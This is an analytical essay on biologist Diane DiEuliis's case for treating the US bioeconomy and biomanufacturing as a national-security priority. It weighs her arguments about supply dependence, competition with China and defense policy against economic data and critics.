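# Diane DiEuliis on the bioeconomy as a national-security priority

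## Who Diane DiEuliis is and what the bioeconomy includes

Diane DiEuliis is a biologist and former US government official who writes about biotechnology and national security. She argues that the ability to make things with engineered biology gives a country economic and military strength, and that the United States could lose its lead in this to China. Like most policymakers, she calls the whole field the bioeconomy.

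She came to the subject from medical research. After a doctorate in biology, she managed research on neurodegenerative diseases at the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, according to her biography at National Defense University. She then moved to the White House science office as assistant director for life sciences and for behavioral and social sciences. She worked there under two presidents on policies that included biosecurity and synthetic biology, according to *Dr. Diane DiEuliis*, a profile by CNAS, a think tank on whose biotechnology task force she sits. She was next deputy director for policy in the health department office that prepares for health emergencies. She then joined National Defense University, the Pentagon's school for senior officers and officials, which now lists her as a former Distinguished Research Fellow and an "Expert Consultant".

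She came to industrial policy through biodefense. She thought her audience at the university knew too little biology, and in *Security Implications of Emerging Biotechnologies*, DiEuliis and Lutes (2016) complained of a "well-entrenched physics-based mindset" at the Defense Department. Neither biography mentions a job in industry or training in economics, though much of her case depends on costs and markets. She publishes her views as her own, not the government's.

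### How biomanufacturing works

Synthetic biology uses engineering methods to design or modify organisms for a chosen purpose. Biomanufacturing uses living cells or their components to make chemicals, materials, medicines or foods, often by fermentation, as in brewing beer. For example, a company could ferment a solvent that refineries now make from petroleum.

Engineers start at a computer, looking for a chain of chemical reactions that turns sugar into the solvent and an enzyme (a protein that speeds up a particular reaction) for each step. The enzymes may come from different organisms, such as a bacterium and a plant, and the engineers find candidates by searching databases of genetic sequences. They then design DNA that encodes the enzymes, order it from a company that synthesizes it, and insert it into a microbe such as yeast. The yeast uses the new genes as it uses its own, making the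 enzymes and starting to turn some of its sugar into solvent.

At first the cell usually makes very little solvent. It also needs sugar to grow, and the solvent may poison it. Engineers therefore test many variants, remove reactions that waste sugar, and try again. A strain that does well in a flask must then do well in a vat of many thousands of liters, where heat, oxygen and sugar spread less evenly. Finally, the company has to separate the solvent from the water and cells, purify it, and convince customers it performs as well as the petroleum version.

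The solvent's price depends heavily on feedstock, the raw material (here sugar) that the microbe turns into a product. In an invented example, sugar costs 40 cents a kilogram and each kilogram yields a quarter of a kilogram of solvent, so the sugar for one kilogram of solvent costs $1.60. Doubling the yield would halve that to 80 cents. In *When Biology Meets the Battlefield*, an interview with the defense outlet War on the Rocks, DiEuliis (2025) said that low yields, high feedstock costs and specialized equipment still hamper production at scale. She conceded that biological products can cost more than their petroleum rivals.

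Companies need fermentation plants to turn even a good microbial strain into a product. PCAST, a council of outside experts that advises the president on science, called the lack of manufacturing capacity the biggest gap in the US bioeconomy. Companies that cannot find plants and trained workers at home sometimes go to Europe or Asia. Much of the security argument rests on the fact that a strain's design can be sent abroad as a computer file, while the tanks and the people who know how to run them stay where that capacity was built.

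### What counts as the bioeconomy, and how big it is

The standard American definition comes from *Safeguarding the Bioeconomy* (2020), a report by the National Academies, the country's scientific advisory bodies. The report defines the bioeconomy as economic activity "driven by research and innovation in the life sciences and biotechnology" and enabled by advances in engineering, computing and information science.

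The National Academies count all pharmaceuticals as part of the bioeconomy, because all of them come out of life-science research. A crop qualifies if growers used genetic engineering, molecular breeding or large-scale computing to develop or raise it, or if its biomass goes into a fermentation that relies on engineered DNA. The National Academies also include DNA sequencers, laboratory software and bioscience patent lawyers, but they exclude forestry for now. European governments tend to include all farming, forestry and food, whether or not they use modern biotechnology.

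The measured size of the bioeconomy can depend mostly on which industries are counted. In a 2015 Agriculture Department report that the National Academies cite, logging, timber and wood products made up 81 percent of the value added in "biobased production", while new kinds of biobased manufacturing made up only 8 percent.

A second choice is whether to count only the industry itself or also the activity around it. For 2016 the National Academies put the direct contribution of the US bioeconomy at $402.5 billion, or 2.2 percent of gross domestic product (GDP). That figure is value added, which is what firms sell minus what they buy from other firms. Including indirect effects (business for suppliers) and induced effects (what workers spend from their wages) raised it to $959.2 billion, or 5.1 percent. The larger number is the source of the common statement that the bioeconomy is worth nearly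 a trillion dollars. The calculation is legitimate, but if every industry were measured this way, the total would be far more than the whole economy. The National Academies labeled the exercise an illustrative experiment.

*The U.S. Biomanufacturing Economy* (Thomas, 2023), a report for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives four estimates that depend on how broadly biomanufacturing is defined and whether indirect effects are included. All manufacturing from biological materials added $438.8 billion, while "advanced" biomanufacturing, which grows biological molecules or alters biological material by non-mechanical means, added $94.6 billion. With supply chains and other indirect effects, the figures rise to $1,363.8 billion and $259.9 billion. The largest estimate is about fourteen times the smallest.

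Some bioeconomy figures are later cited as measuring something different. TEConomy's *Economic Impact of U.S. Industrial Bioeconomy* (2025) estimated that the industrial part of the bioeconomy generated and supported $210.4 billion of output in 2023. Output is total sales, so it counts sugar once when the farmer sells it and again in the price of a solvent made from it. But a paper by the Council on Competitiveness (2026), a business-backed policy group, presents $210 billion as a contribution to GDP. BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade association, gives about $210 billion as the direct impact alone, excluding health care, and puts the total above $830 billion. TEConomy also counts 643,992 jobs, but only 53,302 of these are in the industry itself. The rest are jobs the industry supports, including more than 190,000 in farming.

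No official statistical series settles the matter. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's Next for the U.S. Bioeconomy* points out that industry codes sort goods mainly by what they are. Many bio-based goods differ from competing products only in how they are made, so a fermented solvent and a petroleum-based one can fall into the same category. When the White House asked whether government statisticians could measure the bioeconomy better, Highfill and Chambers (2023), in *Developing a National Measure of the Economic Contributions of the Bioeconomy*, judged that a broad account including farming and forestry was feasible. They judged an account of biotechnology alone "likely infeasible at this time" because it lacked data and an agreed definition.

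The trillion-dollar figures are therefore a poor guide to DiEuliis's argument, which is mostly about biomanufacturing. Thomas's figure of $94.6 billion for advanced biomanufacturing is probably the closest match. The industry's small size today doesn't refute her, since her claim is about where competition is heading, but her case has to rest on growth or strategic importance rather than present size.

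### Three ways to call it a security matter

People who call the bioeconomy a matter of national security can mean quite different things. DiEuliis has made all three of the claims below.

The weapons claim is that someone could use biology to do harm, for instance by recreating an extinct virus or making an existing one more dangerous. Governments have long worried about this and usually respond with biosecurity, meaning measures to prevent the theft, misuse or deliberate release of biological materials, knowledge and tools. DiEuliis and Lutes took the danger seriously, though they noted that turning an agent into a working weapon and spreading it remained hard. But they rejected the habit of viewing all new biotechnology in terms of weapons of mass destruction, which they called "an inappropriate lens".

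The military-supply claim is that armed forces need biological products. In *Biotechnology for the Battlefield*, DiEuliis (2018) listed sensors, fuels, spider-silk body armor, and flame-retardant resins for drones and ship hulls. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created, added in *Maximize the Benefits of Biotechnology and Defense* that the military could make fuel, food and medicine on demand, so that units depend less on vulnerable supply lines.

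The broadest claim is the industrial one, that national power depends on the capacity to make things, so a country that lets biomanufacturing become established abroad grows weaker even if none of the products is military. The National Academies give two reasons: a country funds its defense from its economy, and a country that cannot sustain a vital industry may face coercion or monopoly prices from foreign suppliers. The *Bioeconomy Task Force Interim Report* (2021), from the philanthropic venture Schmidt Futures, compared the danger to what had already happened to other American manufacturing, using the phrase "innovate here, produce there".

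Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support another. A dangerous laboratory-made virus would justify tighter biosecurity but would have no bearing on where solvents should be made. The military would have reason to buy better body armor, but it could buy it from an ally. The industrial claim needs evidence that the industry will matter and that markets, left alone, would put too much of it in the wrong places. On this claim, the National Academies are more cautious than many who cite them. They raise the risk of coercion without quantifying it or analyzing it in depth, and they note that American consumers might still benefit if foreign producers took the lead.

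The claims can also conflict, because industrial success adds to the worry about weapons. In her 2025 interview, DiEuliis observed that the advances that let factories make valuable chemicals at scale could also be used to make harmful ones.

People in the industry seem to understand "security" mainly in the commercial sense. For *Integrating safety, security, sustainability, and social responsibility principles into the U.S. bioeconomy*, Attal-Juncqua, Getz and colleagues (2024) interviewed 31 industry leaders, most of them members of BioMADE, a manufacturing institute that the Defense Department helped set up in 2020. When asked about security, most talked about intellectual property, supply chains, export controls and hacking, and only a few brought up biosecurity. The sample was small and half of those invited did not take part, so this is weak evidence about the industry as a whole.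 But it suggests that officials and executives can agree that security matters while having different dangers in mind.

### Promote and protect

Policy papers on the bioeconomy usually divide their proposals into those that promote it and those that protect it. Promoting the bioeconomy means helping it grow through research money, training, factories and workable regulation. Protecting it means keeping others from stealing from it, sabotaging it or misusing its products. The National Academies group all the risks they describe the same way. Failure to promote includes inadequate research budgets, a shortage of skilled workers and uncertain patent rules, while failure to protect covers the theft of data and inventions as well as biological weapons.

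Recent legislation also falls roughly into promote and protect measures. A Council on Competitiveness overview of bills (2026) includes the proposed Biobased Materials Investment and Production Act, a promote measure, and the BIOSECURE Act, a protect measure aimed at certain foreign biotechnology companies, which became law in December 2025.

The two aims conflict more often than pairing them implies. Visa checks may stop someone from stealing American research, but they may also deter scientists the industry needs. In 2015, 46.9 percent of people with doctorates working in the biological, agricultural and environmental sciences in the United States were foreign-born, according to the National Academies. DiEuliis and Lutes proposed a rule of thumb: growth can bear a small "tax" for biosecurity if the burden is proportionate to the harm it prevents. The rule is sensible, but applying it requires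 an estimate of that harm, which is usually the hardest part.

### Her main texts, 2016 to 2025

DiEuliis wrote some of these publications alone and some with others. The dates come from the publications themselves and from a list at National Defense University.

- June 2016: the workshop paper with Charles Lutes asks for a national approach to biotechnology that covers defense, health and the economy together.
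- April 2018: *Biodata Risks and Synthetic Biology*, with Lutes and James Giordano, deals with the dangers of turning biology into digital data.
- November 2018: *Biotechnology for the Battlefield* asks the Pentagon for a strategy.
- October 2020: a chapter with T.X. Hammes places new technologies within great-power competition.
- March 2021: *Want to Grow the Economy? Try Fermenting It Instead* links biomanufacturing to fragile supply chains.
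- July 2024: *Bolstering Biosecurity Amid the Biotechnology Revolution* argues that the existing tools of biosecurity policy are becoming outdated.
- October 2025: the War on the Rocks interview describes a race for leadership in the bioeconomy.

DiEuliis's university biography mistakenly dates *Biotechnology for the Battlefield* to November 2016. The essay is dated November 27, 2018, and DiEuliis says she first wrote about modernizing biotechnology "back in 2018". But the industrial claim is older than the essay. The 2016 workshop paper had already recommended giving priority to economic security, four years before the pandemic made supply chains a common worry in Washington.

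## Why she counts the bioeconomy as a national-security matter

To make an industry a security matter, DiEuliis has to connect fermentation tanks with national power. She does this piecemeal, in essays and an interview from 2018 to 2025, one of them with co-authors. Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. Biotechnology is a "foundational" technology that many industries will rely on, so a policy that looks only for biological threats misses most of its value (2018, 2025).
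2. Reliance on foreign suppliers is a military weakness, as COVID-19 showed (2021, 2023).
3. China is closing the gap with the United States through strategy and investment (2018, 2021).
4. Mastery of the tools is the best defense against their misuse (2018).

The case for building a domestic industry requires all three claims about usefulness, dependence and China. The claim about misuse relies less on the others.

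### A foundation for other industries

In her 2018 essay, DiEuliis complained that the Pentagon instinctively linked biotechnology with medicine and the health of troops, when it could also deliver "materials, sensors, and fuels". Because of this narrow view, separate offices each handled a piece of the field, and the new Army Futures Command left biotechnology off its list of priorities. One program did engineer organisms for materials and fuels in laboratories across all the services, but its three-year funding was about to end and nobody had decided whether to renew it.

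When DiEuliis called biotechnology "foundational" in 2025, she had more examples. The Air Force was developing a biological cement for runways, developers were piloting biomanufactured chemicals for munitions, and engineered microbes could isolate rare earth metals.

Most of these examples are pilots, and a technology can have uses everywhere but play only a minor part in each. DiEuliis seems aware of this. She said that it was too early to know whether the products would perform well and at a reasonable cost, that biotechnology is in a "hype cycle", and that the Pentagon should keep asking which problems other technologies would solve better.

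*Beyond Biological Defense* (Carlson, Sbragia and Sixt, 2021), a parallel argument by a biotechnology investor and two defense analysts, offers better evidence that biotechnology already matters outside medicine. They estimated that industrial biotechnology accounts for more than 20 percent of the chemicals made in the United States. They loosely inferred a similar share for the chemicals the military uses, though the military may buy a different mix. They also repeated an estimate that biology could supply up to 60 percent of the world economy's physical inputs within ten to twenty years, which is an upper limit rather than a forecast. The premise is sound in a modest form. Officials who look only for threats will overlook useful products, but it is still unclear how many.

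### Dependence on foreign suppliers

The pandemic gave DiEuliis her main evidence on supply. In *Want to Grow the Economy?*, Emanuel, Feeney and DiEuliis (2021) recalled that US stocks of textiles and chemicals nearly ran out within weeks of the World Health Organization's declaration of a pandemic. For decades, companies had moved production abroad and kept inventories as small as possible. All three had helped plan the country's pandemic policies while in government, and they admitted that they had not foreseen the effects of a break in global supply chains. Officials had expected shortages of medicines, but not of chemicals and textiles.

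In her essay in a *Defense Dossier* collection (DiEuliis, Lim and colleagues, 2023), DiEuliis also wrote that drug ingredients and the resins in syringes, pipettes and breathing tubes came from abroad, sometimes from a single supplier on which the rest of the world also relied. She wrote that there was little or no visibility into the supply chain for the nucleic acids in mRNA vaccines.

This shows fragility but not a military weakness. The shortages of 2020 happened without a hostile supplier, because the whole world wanted the same goods at once. Bigger stockpiles, or several suppliers in friendly countries, would also have helped. For the weakness to be military, a rival must be willing to cut off supplies on purpose. The best evidence of that is in *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025), the main report of Congress's biotechnology commission (NSCEB). In late 2024 China cut off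 American access to gallium and germanium, two materials used in semiconductors. The commission cites a government estimate that a complete restriction could cost the US economy $3.4 billion. That is a tiny share of GDP, though the loss could fall heavily on a few weapons programs.

The degree of dependence also varies widely by product. According to NSCEB, China supplied at most 28 percent of US imports of active drug ingredients in any year from 2014 to 2022, but its share of some common medicines, such as ibuprofen, is up to 90 percent. Carlson and colleagues wrote that nobody knows the full extent of the armed forces' dependence, because the government isn't assessing it. They opened with the case of heparin, a blood thinner. Tainted supplies from China led to 81 deaths in the United States in 2007 and 2008. The case involved a failure of quality rather than coercion, and it shows that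 a foreign supplier can do harm unintentionally.

Even where dependence on foreign suppliers is dangerous, biomanufacturing may not end it. DiEuliis gave an example in 2018. A company had genetically engineered silkworms to spin "dragon silk", a promising material for soldiers. Making it at scale would take thousands of silkworms, which eat mulberry leaves, and the United States doesn't have enough mulberry trees, so the company hoped to use farming cooperatives in Vietnam. DiEuliis objected that this would recreate the long, costly supply chains that were already a problem in defense purchasing, with possible single points of failure abroad. She proposed planning a product's whole route to manufacture from the start.

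The example is evidence against the idea that a biological product is automatically a secure one. The material was new and the engineering worked, yet the product would have created a new foreign dependence. In her defense, silkworms are an unusual case. Most biomanufacturing feeds microbes on sugar, and American farms grow plenty of feedstock. A planner might also reasonably accept dependence on Vietnam to escape dependence on China. Still, someone has to check the feedstock, equipment and other inputs for every product. The 2021 article skipped this step when it promised that reshoring would make the country "invulnerable" to unexpected quality problems, which domestic factories can also have.

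### How close China is

DiEuliis wrote in 2018 that China was investing heavily in biotechnology and had dedicated strategies for its military and commercial use. There is good evidence for the strategy. In *Under the Microscope*, a 2024 collection edited by Rolland, the China specialist Anna Puglisi traces two decades of state plans, including a $9.2 billion precision-medicine program that began in 2016. Williams (2026) reported in *China’s surging biotech sector represents both competition and lifeline for the US* that the latest five-year plan aims for a biotechnology industry worth $522 billion by 2030.

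The investment is harder to measure. NSCEB (2026) counted about 1,800 announced state-backed "guidance funds" at their peak in 2021, with capital goals of more than $1.5 trillion. But those were goals rather than money spent, and the funds cover many industries.

The sources cited in the 2021 article don't support one of its figures. Emanuel and colleagues wrote that China's research and development (R&D) spending in biotechnology was 80 percent of the US level and would "massively outstrip" it as China's economy grew. Their two footnotes cite general indicators from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and a news article in *Science*. According to a summary of that article by ITIF (2020), a technology-policy think tank, China's total R&D spending rose 12.5 percent in 2019, to $332 billion. The OECD series also covers all fields, as its use in CSIS's *Is China a Global Leader in Research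 and Development?* shows.

The 80 percent figure therefore appears to be a ratio for all research that was applied to biotechnology. It would be plausible for total R&D. Later data in *Global R&D and International Comparisons*, from the US government's science statistics agency (NCSES), show total R&D of $923 billion in the United States and $812 billion in China after adjusting for prices, a ratio of about 88 percent. For biotechnology alone, NCSES's *Biotechnology R&D and Publications Output* reports that US businesses spent $117.1 billion on R&D in 2022, the most of any economy that reports such figures to the OECD. That ranking doesn't show how China's spending compares with US spending, and the true ratio could be well above or below 80 percent.

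The premise doesn't depend on the number, because other evidence of China's rise is strong, especially in research. According to NSCEB, American researchers published 45 percent of the most-cited papers in synthetic biology in 2010, and Chinese researchers published 13 percent. By 2023 the American share had fallen to 7 percent and the Chinese share had risen to 60 percent. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) counts papers among the most-cited tenth in each field. Its 2026 update puts China ahead in 69 of 74 technologies, and newly ahead of the United States in genetic engineering. ASPI warns that it measures research effort, which may indicate future ability, rather than what a country can do now.

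Drug development has also shifted toward China, which reported a record 5,215 clinical drug trials in 2025 (Zhang, *China's biotech boom*, 2026). A Georgetown University study found that China's share of the world's early drug programs rose from 8 percent to over 32 percent between 2015 and 2024, while the American share fell from 48 to about 37 percent (reported in the South China Morning Post, *China closing in but US leads in biotech quality and commercial reach*, 2026).

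The same article describes a survey of 117 senior Americans in industry and academia by Cure, an affiliate of an investment firm. Respondents put China ahead in clinical development and supply chains, and the United States ahead in capital, in commercialization and talent, and in scaling up experimental products. They called scientific discovery a tie. Eighty-five percent expected the American lead to last ten years or less. These are opinions, but they come from people who know the business.

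The *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in June 2025, also puts the United States narrowly ahead in biotechnology overall. It rates the United States ahead in genetic engineering, vaccine research and agricultural technology, and China ahead in drug production and human capital. The index and ASPI's tracker differ on genetic engineering partly because they measure different things, and the index's results also depend on how its makers weight each part. Ezell, Ostertag and Barbosu (2026), in *China's Burgeoning Biopharmaceutical Competitiveness Demands a US Response*, think that if trends continue, China may reach its goal of leading the world in new medicines within a decade.

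"Closing the gap" is thus a fair description, and China has already passed the United States in published research. But most of this evidence concerns medicine, while DiEuliis's argument is largely about chemicals, materials and fuels, and a count of cancer trials is weak evidence about who will make solvents. Carlson and colleagues noted that reported biotechnology revenues in China were about the same as in the United States, but they considered the Chinese figures even less clear than the American ones.

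### Whether mastery is the best defense

In 2018 DiEuliis argued that, regardless of markets, biotechnology is worth investing in because "mastery of the tools" is the best defense against their misuse, or against adversaries gaining the edge. Seven years later, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) took almost the same view, writing that the best deterrent is to master biotechnology so that the country can prevent, detect and respond to any biological event.

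Her 2023 essay helps explain how the bioeconomy could support national security. Laboratories that sequence genetic material from wastewater and air filters can spot a new pathogen early. They can also check it for signs of engineering, which helps trace an attack, and an attacker who expects to be traced has a reason to hold back. Developers designed COVID-19 vaccines quickly from genetic sequences, but manufacturers had to create the means to produce mRNA vaccines during the emergency. So production capacity, as well as science, can be part of a defense.

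A larger bioeconomy doesn't necessarily make misuse less likely, because it trains more people and makes equipment and services cheaper, and some of those who benefit may be dangerous. Allen, in *Deterrence of Biotechnological Threats* (2026), wants a stronger American industry to deter China, but also warns that the spread of techniques could let small groups with little expertise make biological weapons. He may overstate how easy this is, given the obstacles that DiEuliis and Lutes noted. But DiEuliis shares the general worry, and said in 2025 that AI is making the tools available to more people.

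The best reply for her side is that the tools will spread whatever the United States does, so a country that holds back will face much of the danger with less of the knowledge needed to respond. That is a good argument for expertise in detection, forensics and vaccines, but a much weaker one for the rest of the bioeconomy. A company that becomes excellent at fermenting solvents learns something about growing microbes but little about recognizing an engineered virus, and a solvent plant can't simply switch to vaccines. Mastery is probably necessary for a good defense, but the 2018 essay doesn't show that it is the best one, because it doesn't compare mastery with controls on access or international agreements.

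### The case against a race

DiEuliis said in 2025 that "we are already in a race for global leadership in the bioeconomy". The 2021 article had gone further, expressing the hope that the country would "dominate the bioeconomy". In *The geopolitical turn in biotechnology*, the Dutch policy researchers Mampuys and Sheikh (2025) describe the harm this way of thinking could do. They expect rival blocs with separate standards, less sharing of knowledge between scientists, and screening of foreign students that could reduce the flow of talent. They also expect money to go to defense and commercially promising fields, while fundamental research and work on rare diseases lag behind.

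Mampuys and Sheikh worry most about haste. If each government reasons that "if we do not do it, they will", both may fund work that scientists have so far approached with great caution. One example is mirror life, hypothetical organisms that would be built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules and that immune systems might not recognize. More military research on biology would also strain the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons and has always been hard to enforce. These are mostly predictions, and Mampuys and Sheikh don't measure how much the rivalry has already reduced cooperation. But an accident with an engineered organism could be irreversible, so the risk deserves weight even if it is small.

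The idea of a race with China also fits the drug industry poorly. AstraZeneca, Pfizer and Bristol Myers Squibb have each committed more than $16 billion to collaborations with Chinese drugmakers since the start of 2025, according to Fidler (2025), in *Drugs from China are reshaping biotech. Track the licensing deals here*. American investors and executives fear that blanket bans on such deals would discourage US entrepreneurs, as Wu (2026) reported in *At BIO, tension over China biotech deal regulation looms*. Focusing on China can also distract from problems at home. Respondents to Cure's survey rated US funding cuts a bigger threat than Chinese competition.

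Falling behind in biotechnology may not be permanent, though some advocates of the race imply that it is. NSCEB called it "a setback from which we may never recover", but its own figures show that China went from far behind to far ahead in synthetic biology papers in thirteen years. Catching up in manufacturing may be harder, because skills build up where the factories are, but the commission gives too little evidence that a loss would be permanent.

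Her side has good answers to some of this. China's government also changed its approach. Mampuys and Sheikh write that its plan for 2011 to 2015 mentioned biotechnology mostly in connection with international exchange, while the goals of its 2022 plan were independence and scientific self-reliance. So American restraint might not bring back the old openness. DiEuliis's version of the race is mainly about producing valuable goods, which doesn't require anyone to create dangerous organisms, and she called ethical guidelines and environmental risk assessment "absolutely critical". The United States can also compete with China while cooperating with others. Rostoum (2026), in *Allies in Innovation*, makes the case for competition but proposes a formal partnership between the United States and the European Union.

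The criticism applies most strongly to efforts to hold China back. NSCEB wants to "make America innovate faster, and slow China down", although it would also work with China on biosafety "where prudent". Restricting Chinese access to research reduces scientific cooperation, while building a fermentation plant in Iowa does not. DiEuliis's four premises support building the plant much more directly than they support the restrictions.

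Carlson and colleagues agree with most of DiEuliis's argument but draw somewhat different conclusions. They too call biotechnology foundational, worry about Chinese supplies and want the Pentagon to invest more. But they would begin by measuring the problem, with new industry codes and regular economic data. They point out that the Commerce Department was tracking semiconductors by 1958, when these made up less than 0.1 percent of GDP. They also want American defense officials to talk to the Chinese military about the ethics of biotechnology in war and the risk of escalation. DiEuliis also asks for a clearer view of supply chains in her 2023 essay, but she doesn't propose talks with China in any of her four pieces.

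## Her proposals for building biomanufacturing in the United States

DiEuliis has made three sets of proposals for biomanufacturing. In 2018 she directed her proposals to the Pentagon, in 2021 she and two co-authors proposed a national plan, and in 2023 she suggested which products to start with. Federal policy now resembles much of what she asked for, though others were asking for the same things and some of the programs predate her proposals.

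### What she asked of the Pentagon in 2018

DiEuliis proposed a department-wide "community of interest" to connect the Pentagon's scattered work on biotechnology. Experts from every office involved, from DARPA (the agency for high-risk research) to the offices responsible for troops' health, would weigh risks, benefits and battlefield needs together. The group could grow out of the existing program that engineers organisms for the services and whose scientists already worked with companies and universities.

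The group would also give industry a unified account of what the military needs. DiEuliis thought companies were unlikely to make products for national security on their own initiative.

She saw three ways to acquire a product and expected the department to use a mix of them. It could buy commercial goods off the shelf, such as spider silk that a company already makes for clothing. This is the simplest route, but the military gets only what other customers want. It could ask a company to develop a product specifically for defense, though that product may have only one buyer. Or a military laboratory could build the prototype and have a company scale it up. The government would then keep control of the design, but the company would have to handle the scale-up, which DiEuliis saw as the bottleneck.

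The gap between a working prototype and a product on sale is known as the "valley of death", because a company at that stage has spent its research money but has no sales yet. DiEuliis wanted faster and more flexible funding, including small-business research grants, prizes and competitions, to help companies through it. She also hoped that civilian spin-offs would attract larger firms. Melanin engineered for uniforms, for example, could also go into sunscreen.

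Grants and prizes like these mostly help companies early in the move from research to commercial production, since a prize that covers another year of laboratory work isn't enough to build a factory. The Federation of American Scientists' *De-Risking the U.S. Bioeconomy by Establishing Financial Mechanisms to Drive Growth* says small-business grants narrow the funding gap but don't close it. It proposes a $1 billion Pentagon program of loans, tax credits and guaranteed purchases.

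### The national plan of 2021

Emanuel and colleagues wanted the White House to lead a national strategy. They saw the recovery from the pandemic as a chance to build a new manufacturing base instead of restoring the old one. The main parts of their plan were:

- **Reshoring:** bring production back from abroad, to create manufacturing jobs and reduce the risk of interrupted deliveries.
- **Opportunity zones:** let each region specialize according to its resources, with matching public and private money and building sites that already have permits, roads and utilities.
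- **Retraining:** offer displaced workers paid apprenticeships in return for a commitment to stay on afterwards, and improve science teaching from seventh grade.
- **Bio-based purchasing:** expand BioPreferred, an Agriculture Department program that promotes goods made from plants and other renewable materials.
- **"Buy American" rules:** phase these in for federal purchases that matter to national security.

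Emanuel and colleagues say in the article that reshoring can reduce costs. But many companies moved production abroad because it was cheaper, so bringing it back usually takes a subsidy, a better technology or a customer willing to pay more. Emanuel and colleagues were counting mainly on better technology, so their plan depends heavily on what biomanufacturing costs.

In her 2025 interview, DiEuliis expanded on the regional idea, saying that the Midwest has farms for feedstock, the Northeast has drug companies, the Southeast has trained workers, and the West Coast has start-ups and investors. She also suggested reusing empty factories in the Rust Belt, and pointed to a Philadelphia steel mill that was built to make tanks in the Second World War and is now a biomanufacturing hub. The economic case is clearest for the Midwest, because sugar is bulky and a plant near the corn saves freight.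 The converted mill is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many other factories would be suitable.

Of the two purchasing proposals, BioPreferred rewards products for what they are made from, while "Buy American" rewards them for where they are made. A bio-based floor cleaner qualifies for BioPreferred even if the supply of ordinary floor cleaner is not at risk. Neither proposal is well aimed at security unless officials first identify the goods whose loss would do harm, which is why the article's limit to purchases with "national security implications" matters. Congress has shown interest in the broader approach. Bergeson and Hutton describe a bipartisan Senate bill, reintroduced in August 2025, that would strengthen BioPreferred and let the agriculture secretary set acceptable price premiums, which would be needed only if bio-based goods cost more than the alternatives.

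### What the job multipliers mean

To show that the plan would create work, Emanuel and colleagues cited three multipliers, each giving the number of jobs elsewhere in the economy for every job in the industry itself. The lowest, 1.76 for bio-based products, comes from a 2016 report by Golden, Handfield, Daystar and McConnell for the BioPreferred program. The other two, 5.5 for bioscience as a whole and 18.4 for agricultural feedstock and chemicals (a category that includes biofuels), come from a 2016 report by the consulting firm TEConomy and the trade association BIO. Both reports had sponsors with an interest in promoting the industry.

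The article overstates the effect when it says that each direct job "creates" the others. The multiplier counts jobs at suppliers and jobs supported by workers' spending, but it doesn't subtract the jobs that would have existed anyway. Suppose a new plant employs 100 people and buys corn from farms that employ 500. If those farms previously sold the same corn for animal feed, the plant supports 500 farm jobs without adding any. Some of its 100 workers will have left other employers, and if the plant makes a solvent that replaces one made from petroleum, a refinery may need fewer people.

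A high multiplier can also mean that an industry employs few people directly. With a multiplier of 18.4, a plant with 100 workers supports 1,840 jobs elsewhere. If the owner replaced 50 workers with machines and kept buying the same corn, the multiplier would roughly double, although total jobs would fall. Biofuel plants buy a lot of corn and need few operators, which probably explains much of the 18.4.

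The numbers also vary with the year and how the industry is defined. A 2025 bill, as reproduced by Congress.wiki, gives 1.4 jobs in other sectors for each job in bio-based products, while TEConomy's 2025 totals for the industrial bioeconomy imply about 11. To estimate net new jobs, an economist would have to compare employment if the plant is built with employment if it isn't. The gain would be larger when unemployment is high, as it was when the article appeared in March 2021, and smaller when the plant has to hire people away from other firms.

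### From a list of raw materials to actual plants

In her essay in the 2023 collection by DiEuliis and colleagues, she made a more selective proposal, that the government identify the high-priority raw materials the country buys from China and other foreign suppliers and begin making them at home. She singled out resins for medical supplies. This is a better starting point than reshoring in general because the government would begin with a known dependence and then ask whether biology can replace the supplier.

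The Pentagon was already doing something similar. According to NSCEB's *Field Biotechnology at Scale across the Force*, a chapter of its 2025 report, the department has a list of critical chemicals with weak supply chains, many of which microbes could make. In February 2024, two months after her essay, the department awarded $192.5 million for domestic production of such chemicals. Planning for the award must have started before the essay came out, so the essay can hardly have prompted it.

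The Department of Defense had also adopted a biomanufacturing strategy in March 2023. The department's *DoD Releases Biomanufacturing Strategy* describes three principles: find a customer within the department for each early-stage technology, develop production at home and with allies, and map the industry and track its progress. The first is close to DiEuliis's 2018 call for clear statements of need. The department had announced $1.2 billion of investments in 2022. DiEuliis wrote in 2023 that it would spend over $1.5 billion in five years on plants, standards and training, a figure that probably overlaps with the earlier one.

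BioMADE, the Pentagon-backed manufacturing institute, is meant to help companies across the middle of the valley of death. By early 2025 it had nearly 300 members in 37 states, and Congress had given it $400 million over two years for a network of shared plants where companies could test production before going commercial. But NSCEB reported that in December 2024 a dispute over how to read the law was still preventing BioMADE from building its first plant, in Minnesota. The following April, BioMADE announced an investment of at least $132 million in a 122,000-square-foot plant in Maple Grove, according to CleanTechnica's *US Defense Department Launches Bioeconomy Plan Against Fossil Fuels* (2025). The state also contributed, much as the 2021 plan had envisaged.

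DiEuliis said in 2025 that BioMADE was "making strides" by connecting start-ups with established firms and working on tools and standards for scale-up. But its plants are for trials, and the Federation of American Scientists points out that it doesn't fund commercial-scale projects.

The Pentagon started a separate program for those in 2024, the Distributed Bioindustrial Manufacturing Program. It gave 34 companies just over $60 million in total, an average of less than $2 million each, to plan plants for products such as rocket propellant, jet fuel, ship coatings and textiles for uniforms. The department intended to award up to $100 million per company in a second phase. But the program drew on a fund with many other uses, and in December 2024 neither chamber's spending bill had a line for it. NSCEB asked Congress for at least $762 million over five years. That would pay for seven plants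 at the maximum award, so most of the 34 companies would have to find funding elsewhere or accept much smaller awards.

NSCEB also wanted the Pentagon to promise to buy the products. In an advance market commitment, a buyer agrees to purchase a product at a set price if someone makes it to specification. In an offtake agreement, a buyer commits to take part of a plant's future output. Both give investors a reason to finance a plant, and both go further than DiEuliis's 2018 proposal that the Pentagon communicate its needs clearly. NSCEB would reserve advance market commitments for products that are competitive on cost, schedule and performance. This protects taxpayers, but a strict reading would exclude the products that most need a guaranteed customer.

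### The defense laws of 2026 and 2027

Congress put much of this into the NDAA for fiscal 2026, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025. In *Biotechnology in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), James Giordano, her co-author on biodata, counted 17 new biotechnology provisions. They include a department-wide biotechnology strategy and a Biotechnology Management Office that reports to the deputy secretary. The law also calls for advance market commitments and partnerships with industry to expand domestic supply, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Final FY 2026 NDAA Includes BIOSECURE Act Provisions and New Opportunities* (2025).

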